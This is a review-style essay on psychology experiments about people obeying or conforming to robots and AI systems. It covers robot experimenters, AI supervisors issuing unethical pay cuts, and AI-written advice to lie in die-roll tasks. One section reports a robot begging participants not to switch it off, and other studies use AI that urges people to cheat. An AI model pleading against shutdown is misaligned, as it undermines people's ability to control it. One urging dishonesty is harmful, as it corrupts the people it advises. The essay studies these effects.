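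If the task does matter, its length is a likely reason. Renaming files for eighty minutes gives people many chances to reconsider, and a weaker authority has to persuade them to continue each time. Pressing ten buttons takes much less time. The learner in Burger's version also doesn't protest aloud until 150 volts, so participants have pressed nine buttons before they reach the hardest decision.

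The prods may also matter, because they make people argue with the experimenter in order to quit. Russell and Künstler (2024) propose that many of Milgram's participants continued because they feared a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter. Across Milgram's variations, completion averaged about 11% where people could stop without such a confrontation and 55% where they couldn't. Refusing a robot five times is presumably less embarrassing than refusing a human experimenter, and the swearing in Manitoba suggests that people felt less need to be polite. If so, the gap should grow with the number of confrontations. Researchers could test this by letting half of the participants quit by pressing a button instead of telling someone.

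### The robot's body, voice and position

Experiments that vary a robot's body have mostly failed to find that people obey it more when it looks more human. In the radar experiment, people practised for almost the same time with the Nao as with the Roomba, although the Nao scored about 46 on a 100-point scale of human-likeness and the Roomba less than 1. The two robots shared a voice and a script, and the researchers suspect that human-like behaviour matters more than looks. They also wondered whether the robots were too small and cute, so they gave some of the cadets a Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. Cadets still complied with robots for no more than about 11 minutes on average.

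*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews further experiments in which a more human-like design made no significant difference. The one positive result it cites is from *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, in which Agrawal and Williams found that people complied more often with a robot guard when they perceived it as more human-like. That result is based on people's perceptions of a single robot, not a comparison between designs, and whether they had just obeyed the robot or walked past it may have affected those perceptions.

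The evidence that physical presence increases compliance is stronger, although the effect is modest. In the radar experiment, people practised for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 with the same coach on live video. This difference just missed significance (p = 0.054), but became significant when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand (p = 0.047). The number of images people examined did not differ significantly. Bainbridge and colleagues had earlier found that people were more likely to carry out an odd request, such as throwing books into a bin, when a robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen.

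The same seems true of human authorities. Dolinski found that the experimenter's presence increased obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that the distance between participant and experimenter was one of eight factors that predicted obedience. Physical presence may therefore give even a small robot an advantage over a chatbot on a phone.

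According to the 2025 review, people also complied more when a robot's tone suited the seriousness of the task. For AI systems without a body, Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that people may prefer a personable system but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic.

Giving a robot formal power has had mixed results. Saunderson and Nejat found that a Nao robot was more persuasive when presented as a peer than when it controlled participants' rewards and penalties. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered. In another experiment in the review, however, people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever held authority. A robot can apparently gain influence from a position of authority, but people may resent the robot when that position includes the power to punish them.

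### Embarrassing orders

Some researchers have tested obedience with embarrassing tasks instead of boring or painful ones. In a 2019 experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues, a virtual character or a person on video chat told participants to complete up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, which included galloping like a horse and putting a condom on a banana. About 45% of each group completed all 18, and the two groups reported similar levels of stress and shame.

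Menne (2017) used a Nao robot that told people to insult it or imitate an ape. Participants felt more ashamed afterwards than before, and they reacted more slowly to the robot's commands than to a human's. The delay could mean reluctance, but people may also need longer to make sense of a strange command when a robot gives it.

Replacing the human instructor with a machine clearly did not make the tasks comfortable, since people still felt ashamed. This suggests that a machine's orders don't simply feel like a game. But the shame doesn't show that people cared what the machine thought of them, because galloping like a horse is embarrassing if researchers might be watching, and it may be embarrassing even in private.

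### Were people obeying the robot or the university?

The main objection to all these laboratory experiments is that the robot spoke for an institution. A university had invited the participants, put the robot in charge and set the task. The Manitoba sessions offer some direct evidence of this. Several people looked nervous or guilty when the robot told them it was letting the lead researcher know that the session had ended. One begged it not to tell him and apologised for wanting to stop the research. The researchers, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, said there may have been "a deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person".

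This objection is much stronger against the overall level of obedience than against the gap between the actor and the robot. The university backed both the actor and the Nao robot, so its backing alone can't explain why 86% of participants kept working for the actor and 46% for the robot. Who gave the orders must have mattered as well. But the university's backing could account for most of the 46%, and for nearly all of the 90% in the shock experiment.

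Researchers disagree about how much Milgram's own result depended on Yale. *Engaged followership and toxic science* reports that obedience fell to 48% when Milgram moved to commercial premises in Bridgeport, and to 20% when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. But in *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) ran the shortened procedure inside and outside a university, presenting it as either science or marketing, and found that neither the location nor the framing had a significant effect. Obedience was high throughout, so a ceiling effect may have hidden some of the setting's influence. All of the participants had a human authority, and even those outside a university knew they were taking part in a study.

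Geiskkovitch and colleagues' comparison of robots that seemed autonomous with robots under remote control is also relevant to this objection. If people obey the human behind the robot, making that human more obvious should increase obedience, and it didn't. This counts only slightly against the objection, because the comparison was small and participants in both conditions knew that researchers had set up the session.

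Several designs could give a clearer answer:

- **Use the same words without a robot.** A loudspeaker or a line of text could deliver the prods. If about 46% still stayed to the end, the robot would be adding nothing. The server-like robot's 50% hints at this result, although it too was a machine that people had met as the experimenter.
- **Set the robot against the researcher.** The robot could insist that people continue after a human experimenter has told them that there is enough data. Anyone who stayed would be following the robot against the institution's apparent wishes.
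- **Change the robot's owner.** The same robot could belong to the university, a company or a private person. If obedience stayed the same, the institution would matter less than the objection assumes.
- **Give the order outside an experiment.** People who don't know they are in a study have no experimenter to please.

Agrawal and Williams came closest to the last of these. They stationed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, at the exit of a building, where it gave people instructions through speech, gestures and changes of tone. About 60% complied, although nobody had told them the robot had any right to direct them. Those who complied saw the robot as less aggressive than those who refused did, so intimidation is an unlikely explanation. People may still have assumed the building's owner had put it there. Following an instruction on the way out is also much easier than renaming files for 80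 minutes.

*A Matter of Height* (2025) used a compromise that could work in a laboratory. Participants finished a computer task and learned that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, a robot brought them a tablet with an invitation to answer a voluntary questionnaire of 300 questions, and the researchers counted how many each person agreed to answer. The study compared a short robot with a tall one. Adding a condition in which a person made the same request would show whether people still respond differently to a human and a robot once the official experiment has ended.

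### Chatbots in the experimenter's chair

The Nao in Manitoba could hold a conversation only because a hidden person was controlling it. Current chatbots can converse without one, and they can tailor an answer to each excuse instead of repeating four fixed prods. Experiments with scripted robots may therefore underestimate how readily people would obey a chatbot. But people who use chatbots every day are used to ignoring what they say.

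*When Humans Obey AI* is one of the first attempts to study obedience to an AI system. Across six studies with 972 people, the researchers developed a ten-item questionnaire to measure it. The answers fell into two groups, one about whether AI is a legitimate authority and the other about willingness to defer to it. In the last study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told people to cheat in a dice game. People with higher scores on the questionnaire behaved more dishonestly.

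The questionnaire distinguishes legitimacy from deference, which fits the Manitoba finding that more people accepted the robot's authority than obeyed it. The questionnaire also helps predict who will obey. Without comparison groups, though, it can't show whether a chatbot gets more obedience than a person would, or whether people would have cheated without being asked. The most useful next step would be to run the file-renaming task with a current chatbot, a person and a screen of fixed text.

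### Do orders from a machine make people feel less responsible?

Obedience is worrying partly because people under orders may lose their sense of agency, the feeling that their actions are their own. Direct questions about agency encourage flattering answers, so psychologists often use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When someone presses a key on purpose and hears a tone shortly afterwards, the gap seems shorter than it does after an involuntary movement. Researchers therefore ask people to estimate the gap in milliseconds and treat longer estimates as a sign of weaker agency.

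In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used this measure with real shocks. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent chose freely whether to give the victim a painful shock, earning €0.05 for each. In the other, the commander decided and told the agent what to do, and both earned the money. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds.

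Agents estimated the gap at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Their ratings of their own responsibility fell from 89% to 41%. The commanders did not gain the sense of agency that the agents lost, since their estimates were almost the same whether they were giving orders (477) or just watching (475).

This resembles Milgram's idea that people under orders hand over responsibility. But the experiment measured only how it felt to follow orders, so it doesn't show that a weaker sense of agency makes people obey. The commander was another participant who would soon swap roles, so the effect does not require an established authority.

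Barlas (2019), in *When robots tell you what to do*, tested whether a machine's instructions weaken the sense of agency as a human's do. Participants pressed keys of their own choice or keys that a human or a humanoid robot told them to press. Instructed presses produced less intentional binding, an implicit measure of agency, and lower ratings of control than freely chosen ones, and the results for human and robot instructions were comparable. So a machine's instructions can weaken the sense of agency, and much of the effect probably comes from not choosing the action oneself. The key presses only produced tones or pictures, so the experiments leave open whether the same happens when a machine orders someone to cause harm.

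In a later study by Caspar's group, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants gave a human or a robot orders about shocking a victim. They either decided whether the victim should get a shock or passed on the experimenter's decision. Their sense of agency did not differ between these two roles, whether a human or a robot took the orders. The result is relevant to military drones, but not to people who take orders from a machine.

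In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They reported less responsibility when they interacted with either of two AI systems, but their implicit sense of agency went up in the morally difficult situations. A person who says "the AI decided" may therefore still experience the action as their own.

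### When the robot asks not to be switched off

People also give orders to robots, and a robot can object. Briggs and Scheutz studied robots that protest against a person's commands as a possible way to prevent unethical outcomes. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had participants complete tasks with a Nao robot, after which the experimenter told them they could switch it off if they liked. In some sessions the robot begged to stay on, and some of the participants who heard this left it on.

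The Nao had no authority over these people and no power to reward or punish them, so obedience in the strict sense is an unlikely explanation. Some may have felt sorry for it, and others may have taken its plea as a reason to doubt that they should press the switch. The experimenter had also left the choice to them, which made it easy to give in. If the experimenter had insisted, participants would have had to choose between a person's order and a robot's plea, and the result would have been a much better measure of the plea's influence.

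## Will people do wrong because an AI tells them to?

Obedience in the shock experiment was too high to show whether people resist a machine's wrongful orders more than a person's. Experiments set in imagined workplaces are more sensitive because they measure how far each person complies with a boss. In these experiments, people follow an AI boss's unethical instruction, but not as far as they follow a human boss's. A similar gap appears when the boss recommends a good deed, so people probably give less weight to an AI boss's instructions in general and are not especially wary of its bad ones.

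### An instruction to cut a single parent's pay

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four online experiments with 1,701 people in total. In the first, 491 people imagined working as a human-resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They recommended a pay cut between $0 and $5,000 for Jamie Williams, an assistant who earned $38,500 a year and was raising a two-year-old alone. Their supervisor then told them to cut Jamie's pay by $4,151, saying that single parents were likely to miss more work. After that, they made a final recommendation.

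The researchers gave no information about how well Jamie worked, so only family status could justify the larger cut. A separate group of 151 people gave the instruction an average rating of 2.1 on a scale from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

For some participants the supervisor was Alex Davie, a senior HR specialist, and for others it was CompNet, an AI program. Either one would decide on the participant's performance reviews, promotions and pay rises. The researchers scored how far each person moved towards the instruction:

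adherence = (final figure − first figure) / (instructed figure − first figure)

A score of 0 means the person did not move, and 1 means they adopted the supervisor's figure. The average score was 0.31 under Alex and 0.24 under CompNet. At these averages, someone who first suggested $1,000 would have ended at about $1,980 under Alex and $1,760 under CompNet. The gap is statistically significant but small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the human supervisor would have moved further about 57% of the time.

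In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, 320 participants recommended a bonus of 0 to 100 cents for a partner. They believed the partner was an unemployed single parent with a child under three, but the researchers had made up the profile. The supervisor then wrote in a chat box that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted, and that the bonus should be 8 cents. Adherence was 0.40 with a human supervisor and 0.29 with an AI, so the gap persisted when people thought a stranger would lose money. At those rates, someone who first suggested 50 cents would have ended at about 33 cents with the human and 38 with the AI.

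It's less clear that these people were obeying. In the bonus experiment, participants could earn up to 20 cents by correctly predicting their partner's performance on a concentration task, so some may have treated the supervisor's message as a useful forecast. Lanz and colleagues point out that in the pay-cut scenario, people may have assumed that Alex, unlike CompNet, knew Jamie personally and had further reasons for the cut. If so, part of what looks like obedience was informational influence. No one received the same figure from a source without authority, so we also can't tell how much people would have moved towards any number they saw.

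An exploratory analysis of the first experiment estimated how each participant would have reacted to the other supervisor. It predicted that 90% of them would adhere less to the AI than to the human. The predicted gap was larger among older and more experienced workers, and among people who said they generally follow their superiors without question. A habit of obeying human bosses apparently doesn't transfer automatically to an AI supervisor. The gap was also larger among people who were optimistic about AI, which is surprising if liking AI makes people defer to it. The coins task showed no such link either.

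### Do people discount a boss that seems to have no mind?

Lanz and colleagues explain the gap by perceived mind, the extent to which people believe something can think, plan and feel emotions. On this account, people are reluctant to follow an AI on a moral matter because it seems unable to understand what is at stake.

The first experiment gives only weak evidence for this. Participants explained their decisions in writing, and the researchers used a language model to test which of four questionnaire measures these explanations best predicted. The explanations best predicted perceived mind, with a correlation of 0.28, but they predicted the belief that the supervisor was prejudiced almost as well, with a correlation of 0.27.

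A statistical model estimated that the difference in perceived mind lowered adherence to the AI by 0.14, about twice the gap in adherence it was meant to explain. Taken literally, this implies that people would follow an AI further than a human if both seemed to have equal minds. But people rated the supervisors after making their decisions, so a simpler possibility is that following a supervisor led them to rate it as more thoughtful.

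The next two experiments are a better test, because the researchers varied how much of a mind the supervisor appeared to have. The supervisor gave the same instruction to cut pay, this time in a voice message.

| Supervisor | Experiment | Perceived mind (7-point scale) | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with low computing power, no emotions and a robotic voice | 2 | 2.47 | 0.27 |
| AI with no special description | 3 | 2.66 | 0.27 |
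| AI with high computing power, emotions and a human-like voice | 2 | 3.29 | 0.27 |
| Person who is poor at planning and empathy | 3 | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| Person with no special description | 2 | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| Person who is good at planning and empathy | 3 | 5.06 | 0.42 |

The last column is flat for four rows and then jumps, so adherence does not rise steadily with perceived mind. A threshold between 3.6 and 4.4 would fit this pattern, and Lanz and colleagues suggest that a supervisor may need to reach some minimum level of perceived mind, possibly a different one for humans and machines. But they suggested this after seeing the results, and no AI in these experiments seemed to have as much mind as an ordinary person. A decisive test would need an AI that did.

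The drop for the less capable person also has a simpler explanation. The researchers described this supervisor as having a limited ability to plan ahead and think things through, so people may have given less weight to someone who seemed like an incompetent manager, without making any judgement about minds.

### Good advice from an AI also counts for less

In *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people comply less with AI bosses than with human ones even when the boss recommends something good. This suggests that wrong instructions aren't the main reason people resist AI bosses. They ran six scenario experiments, numbered 1a to 5, with 1,642 participants, including those in pilot studies. People imagined being an employee, said how much they would give or do for a good cause, heard their supervisor's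 recommendation and decided again. The compliance score used the same formula as Lanz and colleagues' adherence score.

| What the supervisor wanted | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a single parent's pay by $4,151 (Lanz and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Give a single parent a bonus of only 8 cents (Lanz and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Volunteer 416 hours a year for the environment (Xu and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.34 |
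| Walk 14,000 steps a day to raise money for charity (Xu and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Give 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a team member in hardship (Xu and colleagues) | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Give 5,600 yuan for a colleague's sick child (Xu and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The AI had about a quarter less influence than the human when the instruction was wrong, and between 30% and 50% less when the recommendation was good. The tasks and participants differed, so these results don't show that people resist an AI's good advice more than its bad orders. People given one of the good recommendations were also told they were free to choose, whereas the pay cut was an instruction.

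The first volunteering result is also shaky. The formula gives extreme scores to people whose first figure is close to the recommended one. Someone who planned 400 hours, heard a recommendation of 416 and then chose 300 would score −6.25. Scores in the AI group varied widely, and the gap was only just significant (p = 0.047). The later experiments are more convincing because the gap kept appearing with different good causes.

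An AI supervisor's weaker influence would therefore protect someone like Jamie a little, but the family of the sick child would also receive a smaller donation. Lanz and colleagues note that companies could in principle replace human supervisors with AI to reduce obedience to unethical orders, but they hesitate to recommend it because people still obeyed the AI to a considerable extent. The protection could also disappear if an AI supervised more people than a human would. In the bonus experiment, the human influenced people about 1.4 times as much as the AI did, so an AI that gave the same instruction to 1.5 times as many employees would do more harm in total.

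Neither team tested a morally neutral instruction, such as an instruction to order paper from a particular supplier. Testing one would show whether people follow AI bosses less on everything or only when morality is involved.

### Fear of being judged

Xu and colleagues think that people follow an AI supervisor less because they worry less about what it thinks of them, a worry psychologists call evaluation apprehension. In the experiment about the team member in hardship, participants rated statements about this worry, for example that the supervisor would look down on them if they performed poorly. The average rating was 4.25 for a human supervisor and 3.83 for an AI. This difference could account for only about a ninth of the gap in compliance. In the experiment about the sick child, the worry accounted for about 40% of the gap.

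Their most useful experiment manipulated this worry directly. 272 people imagined that they had received a 10,000-yuan bonus and that their company was collecting for earthquake victims. Some read that their supervisor, either a human or an AI, would evaluate everything they said and did, including this donation. The others read that the supervisor would evaluate only their performance at work. When the donation would be evaluated, compliance was 0.72 with the human supervisor and 0.50 with the AI. When it wouldn't be, average compliance fell to 0.26 and no longer differed significantly between the two supervisors.

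This suggests that people follow a human boss more than an AI partly because the boss is watching and judging them. In Kelman's terms, this would be compliance in the narrow sense, which needs surveillance. It would also be a form of normative influence, since people give more to look good. But participants who read that the AI would judge their donation still followed it less than others followed a human, so fear of evaluation can't be the whole explanation unless an evaluation by an AI matters less to people than one by a person.

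Xu and colleagues also tested whether perceived mind explained the gap. Overall ratings of the supervisor's mind did not, and neither did ratings of its capacity to feel. Ratings of its ability to think, plan and communicate explained a small part, mostly because the AI seemed worse at communicating. Lanz and colleagues measured fear that the supervisor would take revenge, which is close to the fear of being judged. It was only weakly related (0.09) to participants' written explanations. This is weak evidence against Xu and colleagues' account, since people may not admit to being afraid, and worrying that a boss will look down on you is different from expecting revenge.

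The two teams also disagree about whether making an AI more human-like gives it more influence. In Xu and colleagues' last experiment, an AI called Archie introduced itself in the first person ("Hi! I'm Archie"), while another called CyBer was described in the third person. Compliance with a recommendation to volunteer at a children's home was 0.62 for Archie, 0.42 for CyBer and 0.72 for a human. In Lanz and colleagues' second experiment, giving the AI a human name, a human-like voice and supposed emotions made no difference. Perhaps a human-like manner helps an AI to encourage good deeds but not bad ones. The difference could equally come from the wording of the descriptions. By contrast, Georgia Tech researchers found that people are more likely to obey a robotic-sounding AI.

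### Who cheats when an AI tells them to?

Some people may readily do wrong for an AI even if the average person gives its instructions less weight than a human's. *When Humans Obey AI* tries to identify these people with the Obedience to AI Scale, a questionnaire on legitimacy and deference.

The researchers propose two motives for obeying. One is submission, in which a person conforms and lets the AI decide. The other is exploitation, which they link to dominance. Someone with this motive would presumably follow an AI when its directive suits their own ends. High scorers tended to be less agreeable and less open to experience, to see AI as more human-like and to think less critically when using it. They also scored higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

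Someone who wants to cheat and welcomes an AI's order as cover is exploiting the order, which is obedience only in a loose sense. They are acting on their own wishes rather than treating the AI as an authority, and would probably accept the same cover from anyone else.

This makes it hard to interpret the finding that high scorers cheated more in a die-roll task when a GPT-4o chatbot told them to. The study's abstract mentions no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the cheating was due to the chatbot. High scorers may be more dishonest in general, as their Dark Triad scores suggest.

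### An order or an excuse?

An earlier die-roll experiment did include a human source and a group that received no message, although its AI gave advice instead of orders. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. They paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants £0.50 for each point reported. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but honest reports would average 3.5 across a group.

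Most participants first read a short text encouraging them either to be honest or to lie. People had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, an open-source language model, had generated the rest after further training on the human texts. Leib and colleagues screened both kinds for clarity and used 20 texts of each type, so the AI's advice was fairly similar in quality to the human advice by design.

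Without advice, the average reported die roll was 3.99, above the 3.5 expected from honest reporting, so people already cheated a little. The average rose to 4.60 after AI-written advice to lie and 4.59 after human-written advice to lie, more than doubling the excess over honest reporting. The share of people who reported a six rose from 21% to 32% with the AI's advice and to 39% with human advice, but the difference between the two sources was not significant. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 5% of those who rolled a lower number claimed a six when given no advice, compared with 19% after the AI's advice.

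These participants did not know who had written the text, and they guessed no better than chance. But knowing the source made almost no difference. Participants who knew that an AI had written the advice to lie reported 4.62 on average, and those who knew that a person had written it reported 4.59. Telling people that a text is AI-generated, a safeguard regulators often propose, did not protect them.

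The participants were clearly not obeying, because the adviser was a stranger or a text generator with no right to command them and no way of finding out what they did. The advice could have given them an excuse to do something that many people already found tempting. Participants who read advice to lie rated overreporting as more justifiable than those who read advice to be honest (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale). They also rated it as more common, so the advice may also have worked by convincing them that everyone else was lying too. Participants gave these ratings after the die roll, so some may have been defending what they had just done.

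The effect of honest advice is better evidence for the excuse explanation. It was close to zero, with averages of 4.01 for the AI's texts and 3.93 for the human ones. People without advice already averaged above 3.5, so there was cheating to reduce, and honest advice should have reduced it if participants had followed the adviser out of trust or respect. Advice had a clear effect only when following it increased people's pay.

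In the GPT-4o study, too, the AI told people to do something that paid. A simple change could distinguish obedience from an excuse: the AI could tell people to report a one whatever they rolled. This is just as dishonest, but it would usually cost them money. People who obey the AI should still do it, while people looking for an excuse should not. The pay-cut experiments come somewhat closer to testing obedience, because participants did not pocket the money they took from Jamie, although they could expect a better review for cutting costs. (The reverse problem, in which people instruct an AI to cheat for them, is the subject of Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.)

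### Which explanation fits the wider evidence?

A human had more influence than an AI in the workplace scenarios, but not in the die-roll experiment or the coins task. Perceived mind doesn't explain this well, because an anonymous stranger has as much of a mind as a manager does. Fear of being judged explains it better, because a manager can hold a refusal against someone, whereas the stranger never learns what they reported. The pattern is only suggestive, since the experiments also differed in the task, the money at stake and whether people received an order, a rule or advice.

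A much larger body of research is relevant to both explanations. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to a machine partner and to a human partner who performed equally well. Its meta-analysis used 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies. The machines, which the review calls agents, included robots, virtual characters and chatbots.

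People attributed less agency to machines than to humans, by 0.71 standard deviations, and less responsibility for what happened, by 0.51. This supports the perceived-mind explanation's first claim, that machines seem less able to act intentionally. The evidence is much weaker for its second claim, that people therefore follow machines less. Social alignment, which includes taking a partner's advice, was almost identical for machines and humans, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.10 to 0.09. Trusting behaviour, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, was also about equal. If seeming to lack agency were enough to make people ignore a partner, both measures should have been lower for machines. A gap as large as the one in the pay-cut experiments would fall outside the interval for social alignment. However, that category also covers behaviour such as copying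 a partner's movements, which could hide a difference in advice-taking.

People also showed less moral engagement with machines than with humans, by 0.38 standard deviations. For example, they felt less guilty. This fits the idea that a machine's disapproval hurts less, but only eight studies measured moral engagement, and it mostly concerns how people treat their partner rather than whether they do what the partner says. None of the 23 types of response in the meta-analysis was obedience to an order. Reduced guilt might make people more willing to refuse an AI that tells them to do wrong, but it might also make them more willing to do wrong in front of one.

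The excuse explanation assumes that people can hold the adviser partly responsible. If they hold machines less responsible than people, "the AI told me to" should be a poorer excuse than "my boss told me to". In the die-roll experiment, however, participants assigned about the same share of responsibility to an AI adviser (28 on a scale where 100 meant all of it) as to a human one (27). Zhou and colleagues' results may explain why. The gap in responsibility between machines and people was large (0.63) in nine studies in which participants imagined an interaction, but small and not significant (0.19) in three in which they actually interacted with the partner.

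Most of the evidence on AI supervisors comes from imagined jobs. People may picture a cold machine when they read about CompNet and react differently to one they work with every day. Lanz and colleagues' bonus experiment is somewhat reassuring because the gap between human and AI supervisors remained when people exchanged chat messages with a supervisor and believed that a real person would lose money. But the supervisor's messages were scripted, and the exchange was brief. The newest studies in the meta-analysis date from 2024, so they can't show how much people blame the AI systems they use now, or how much they mind being judged by them.

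## Do people conform to a group of machines?

A group can influence people without telling them what to do, as the majority did in Asch's line experiment. If machines can exert the same pressure, anyone can create a majority by running more copies. So far, adults have mostly ignored groups of robots that are plainly wrong, but they do follow groups of machines when they are unsure of the answer and think the machines might know it. The evidence that adults want a machine's approval is weaker, and much of it is self-reported.

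### The "computers are social actors" hypothesis

In the 1990s, Reeves, Nass and their colleagues ran experiments in which people treated computers much as they treat each other. Users rated a computer's performance more highly when they entered their ratings on that computer than when they used a different one, as if they were being polite. They also applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices, and preferred a computer whose "personality" resembled their own.

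The "computers are social actors" hypothesis holds that people apply social rules to machines automatically, however much they know about computers. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) reason that if this is true, people of any age should involuntarily give in to pressure from a group of robots.

That prediction goes well beyond the original experiments. People lose nothing by being polite to a computer, but to go along with Asch's majority they have to say something that looks false. They might be polite out of habit but stop to think before conforming.

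### Children and adults with three robots

Vollmer and colleagues gave 60 adults Asch's task on a television screen. Twenty worked alone, twenty answered after three people who were secretly helping the researchers, and twenty answered after three Nao robots, the small humanoids that also gave orders in the Manitoba experiment. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the people or robots all named the same wrong line. To make the robots seem like individuals, the researchers called them Snap, Crackle and Pop, gave each its own voice and eye colour, and programmed them to fidget, blink and sometimes look at the participant after answering.

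When people answered with a group of humans, their odds of answering correctly on the 12 rigged rounds were about 80% lower than when they worked alone, and 83% of their errors matched the group's answer. With the robots, accuracy did not fall. Twenty people are too few to rule out a small effect, and the 95% confidence interval includes a drop of up to 37% in the odds of a correct answer, but that would still be far smaller than the drop with humans.

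This is good evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, that adults can't help responding to machines socially. The participants may have felt no pressure from the robots, or felt some and resisted it. We can't tell which, because the experiment recorded only their answers.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots made more errors than those tested alone on the rigged rounds but not on the other six, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. On the rigged rounds, 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer. This is a share of errors, not of children or of all their answers. Some matches could also have been chance, because each round offered two wrong lines and a child who guessed between them would match the robots half the time. If all the errors that weren't copied were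 such guesses, about half of the errors came from copying the robots.

No children did the task with other children, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly as fellow participants. So the experiment can't show whether robots influence children as much as classmates do. Children may be easier to sway, whoever is in the majority.

It is also unclear why the children gave in. Vollmer told Bruce Bower of Science News that children may see a robot as "a social character" rather than a machine. But the children may have thought the robots had better eyesight, or trusted them because an adult at their school had introduced the robots as part of an "eye test". Vollmer and colleagues accept that the adult may have given the robots authority, but argue that this would still be peer pressure. That stretches the term, because a child who trusts the robots on an adult's word isn't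 necessarily trying to fit in with them.

Bielefeld University suggests that the robots may have been too small to influence the adults. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, object that people are more likely to meet a robot in a mostly human group than to face a group of robots alone. They studied mostly human groups and concluded that a robot can make adults conform. In a mixed group, however, the robot's influence is harder to separate from that of the people around it.

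### What changes when the answer is unclear?

An earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) also found that adults resist a group of robots. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) gives detailed results from the same team and set-up, so the two papers are best treated as one finding. Students in New Zealand compared lines and gave the past tense of English verbs after four Nao robots or four actors had answered. The robots used recordings of the actors' voices. The robots and actors always gave verbs the regular "-ed" ending, even when this produced words like "runned".

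| Share of answers ending in "-ed" | Alone | After four robots | After four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs with only an irregular past tense, such as "run" | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Verbs with two accepted past tenses, such as "dive" | 39% | 43% | 59% |

The robots shifted answers about a fifth to a quarter as much as the people did, and their effect across the verb and line tasks was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that robots had less influence than people, but with only 19 participants in the robot group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

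Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (*Humans Conform to Robots*, 2018) suspected that robots hadn't influenced people in earlier experiments because the right answer was too obvious. They replaced the lines with pictures from Dixit, a card game with dreamlike illustrations. Thirty people each played 20 rounds with three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped toy robots 15 cm tall. In each round, players chose which of six cards best fitted a word such as "irony" or "escape". Only half of the participants then saw how many players had picked each card, but everyone could change their answer before a fourth robot announced the correct card.

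In six rounds, all three robots chose the same plausible card, which differed from the participant's. Participants who saw these choices switched to the robots' card 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not. Salomons and colleagues describe the 29% as similar to Asch's 37%, but switching between two plausible cards is much easier than denying what one can see. The experiment had no comparison group with people in place of the robots, so it can't show whether people would have had more influence.

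The positive and negative results are compatible because the tasks mostly test different kinds of influence. When the right line is obvious, the group's answers add little information, so any influence is probably normative. When two cards fit equally well, the group's choice is evidence about which is correct, so the influence can be informational.

Participants' behaviour and explanations in the card game mostly fit informational influence. When asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices said the robots were better at the game or that a majority was more likely to be right. None mentioned peer pressure. In the round where one card fitted best, nobody switched. Participants who had followed the robots did so again in the next such round 55% of the time if they had turned out to be right, and 29% of the time if they had turned out to be wrong. These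 percentages rest on only about 26 changes of answer, but we would expect this pattern if people were judging the robots' competence.

There are also signs of normative influence. Participants who saw the robots' choices reported feeling more pressure to change their answers than those who did not, and people who reported more pressure switched more often (a correlation of 0.63). However, they gave these ratings after the game, so some may have inferred from their switching that they had felt pressure.

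Even when people are uncertain, a machine has informational influence only if they have some belief that its answer is right. The verb experiment included verbs with two accepted past tenses, such as "dived" and "dove", yet the robots had little effect. Native English speakers probably saw no reason to think that a robot would be better than they were at choosing between the two forms.

### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

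If people follow machines that seem to know the answer, their conformity should depend on the type of question. In *Under Pressure* (Hertz and Wiese, 2018), participants saw answers from humans, robots or computers before doing analytical and social tasks. According to the summary in *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022), people conformed equally to humans and machines on the analytical tasks, but more to humans on the social ones. Hertz and Wiese attribute this to how well each source seemed to suit the task.

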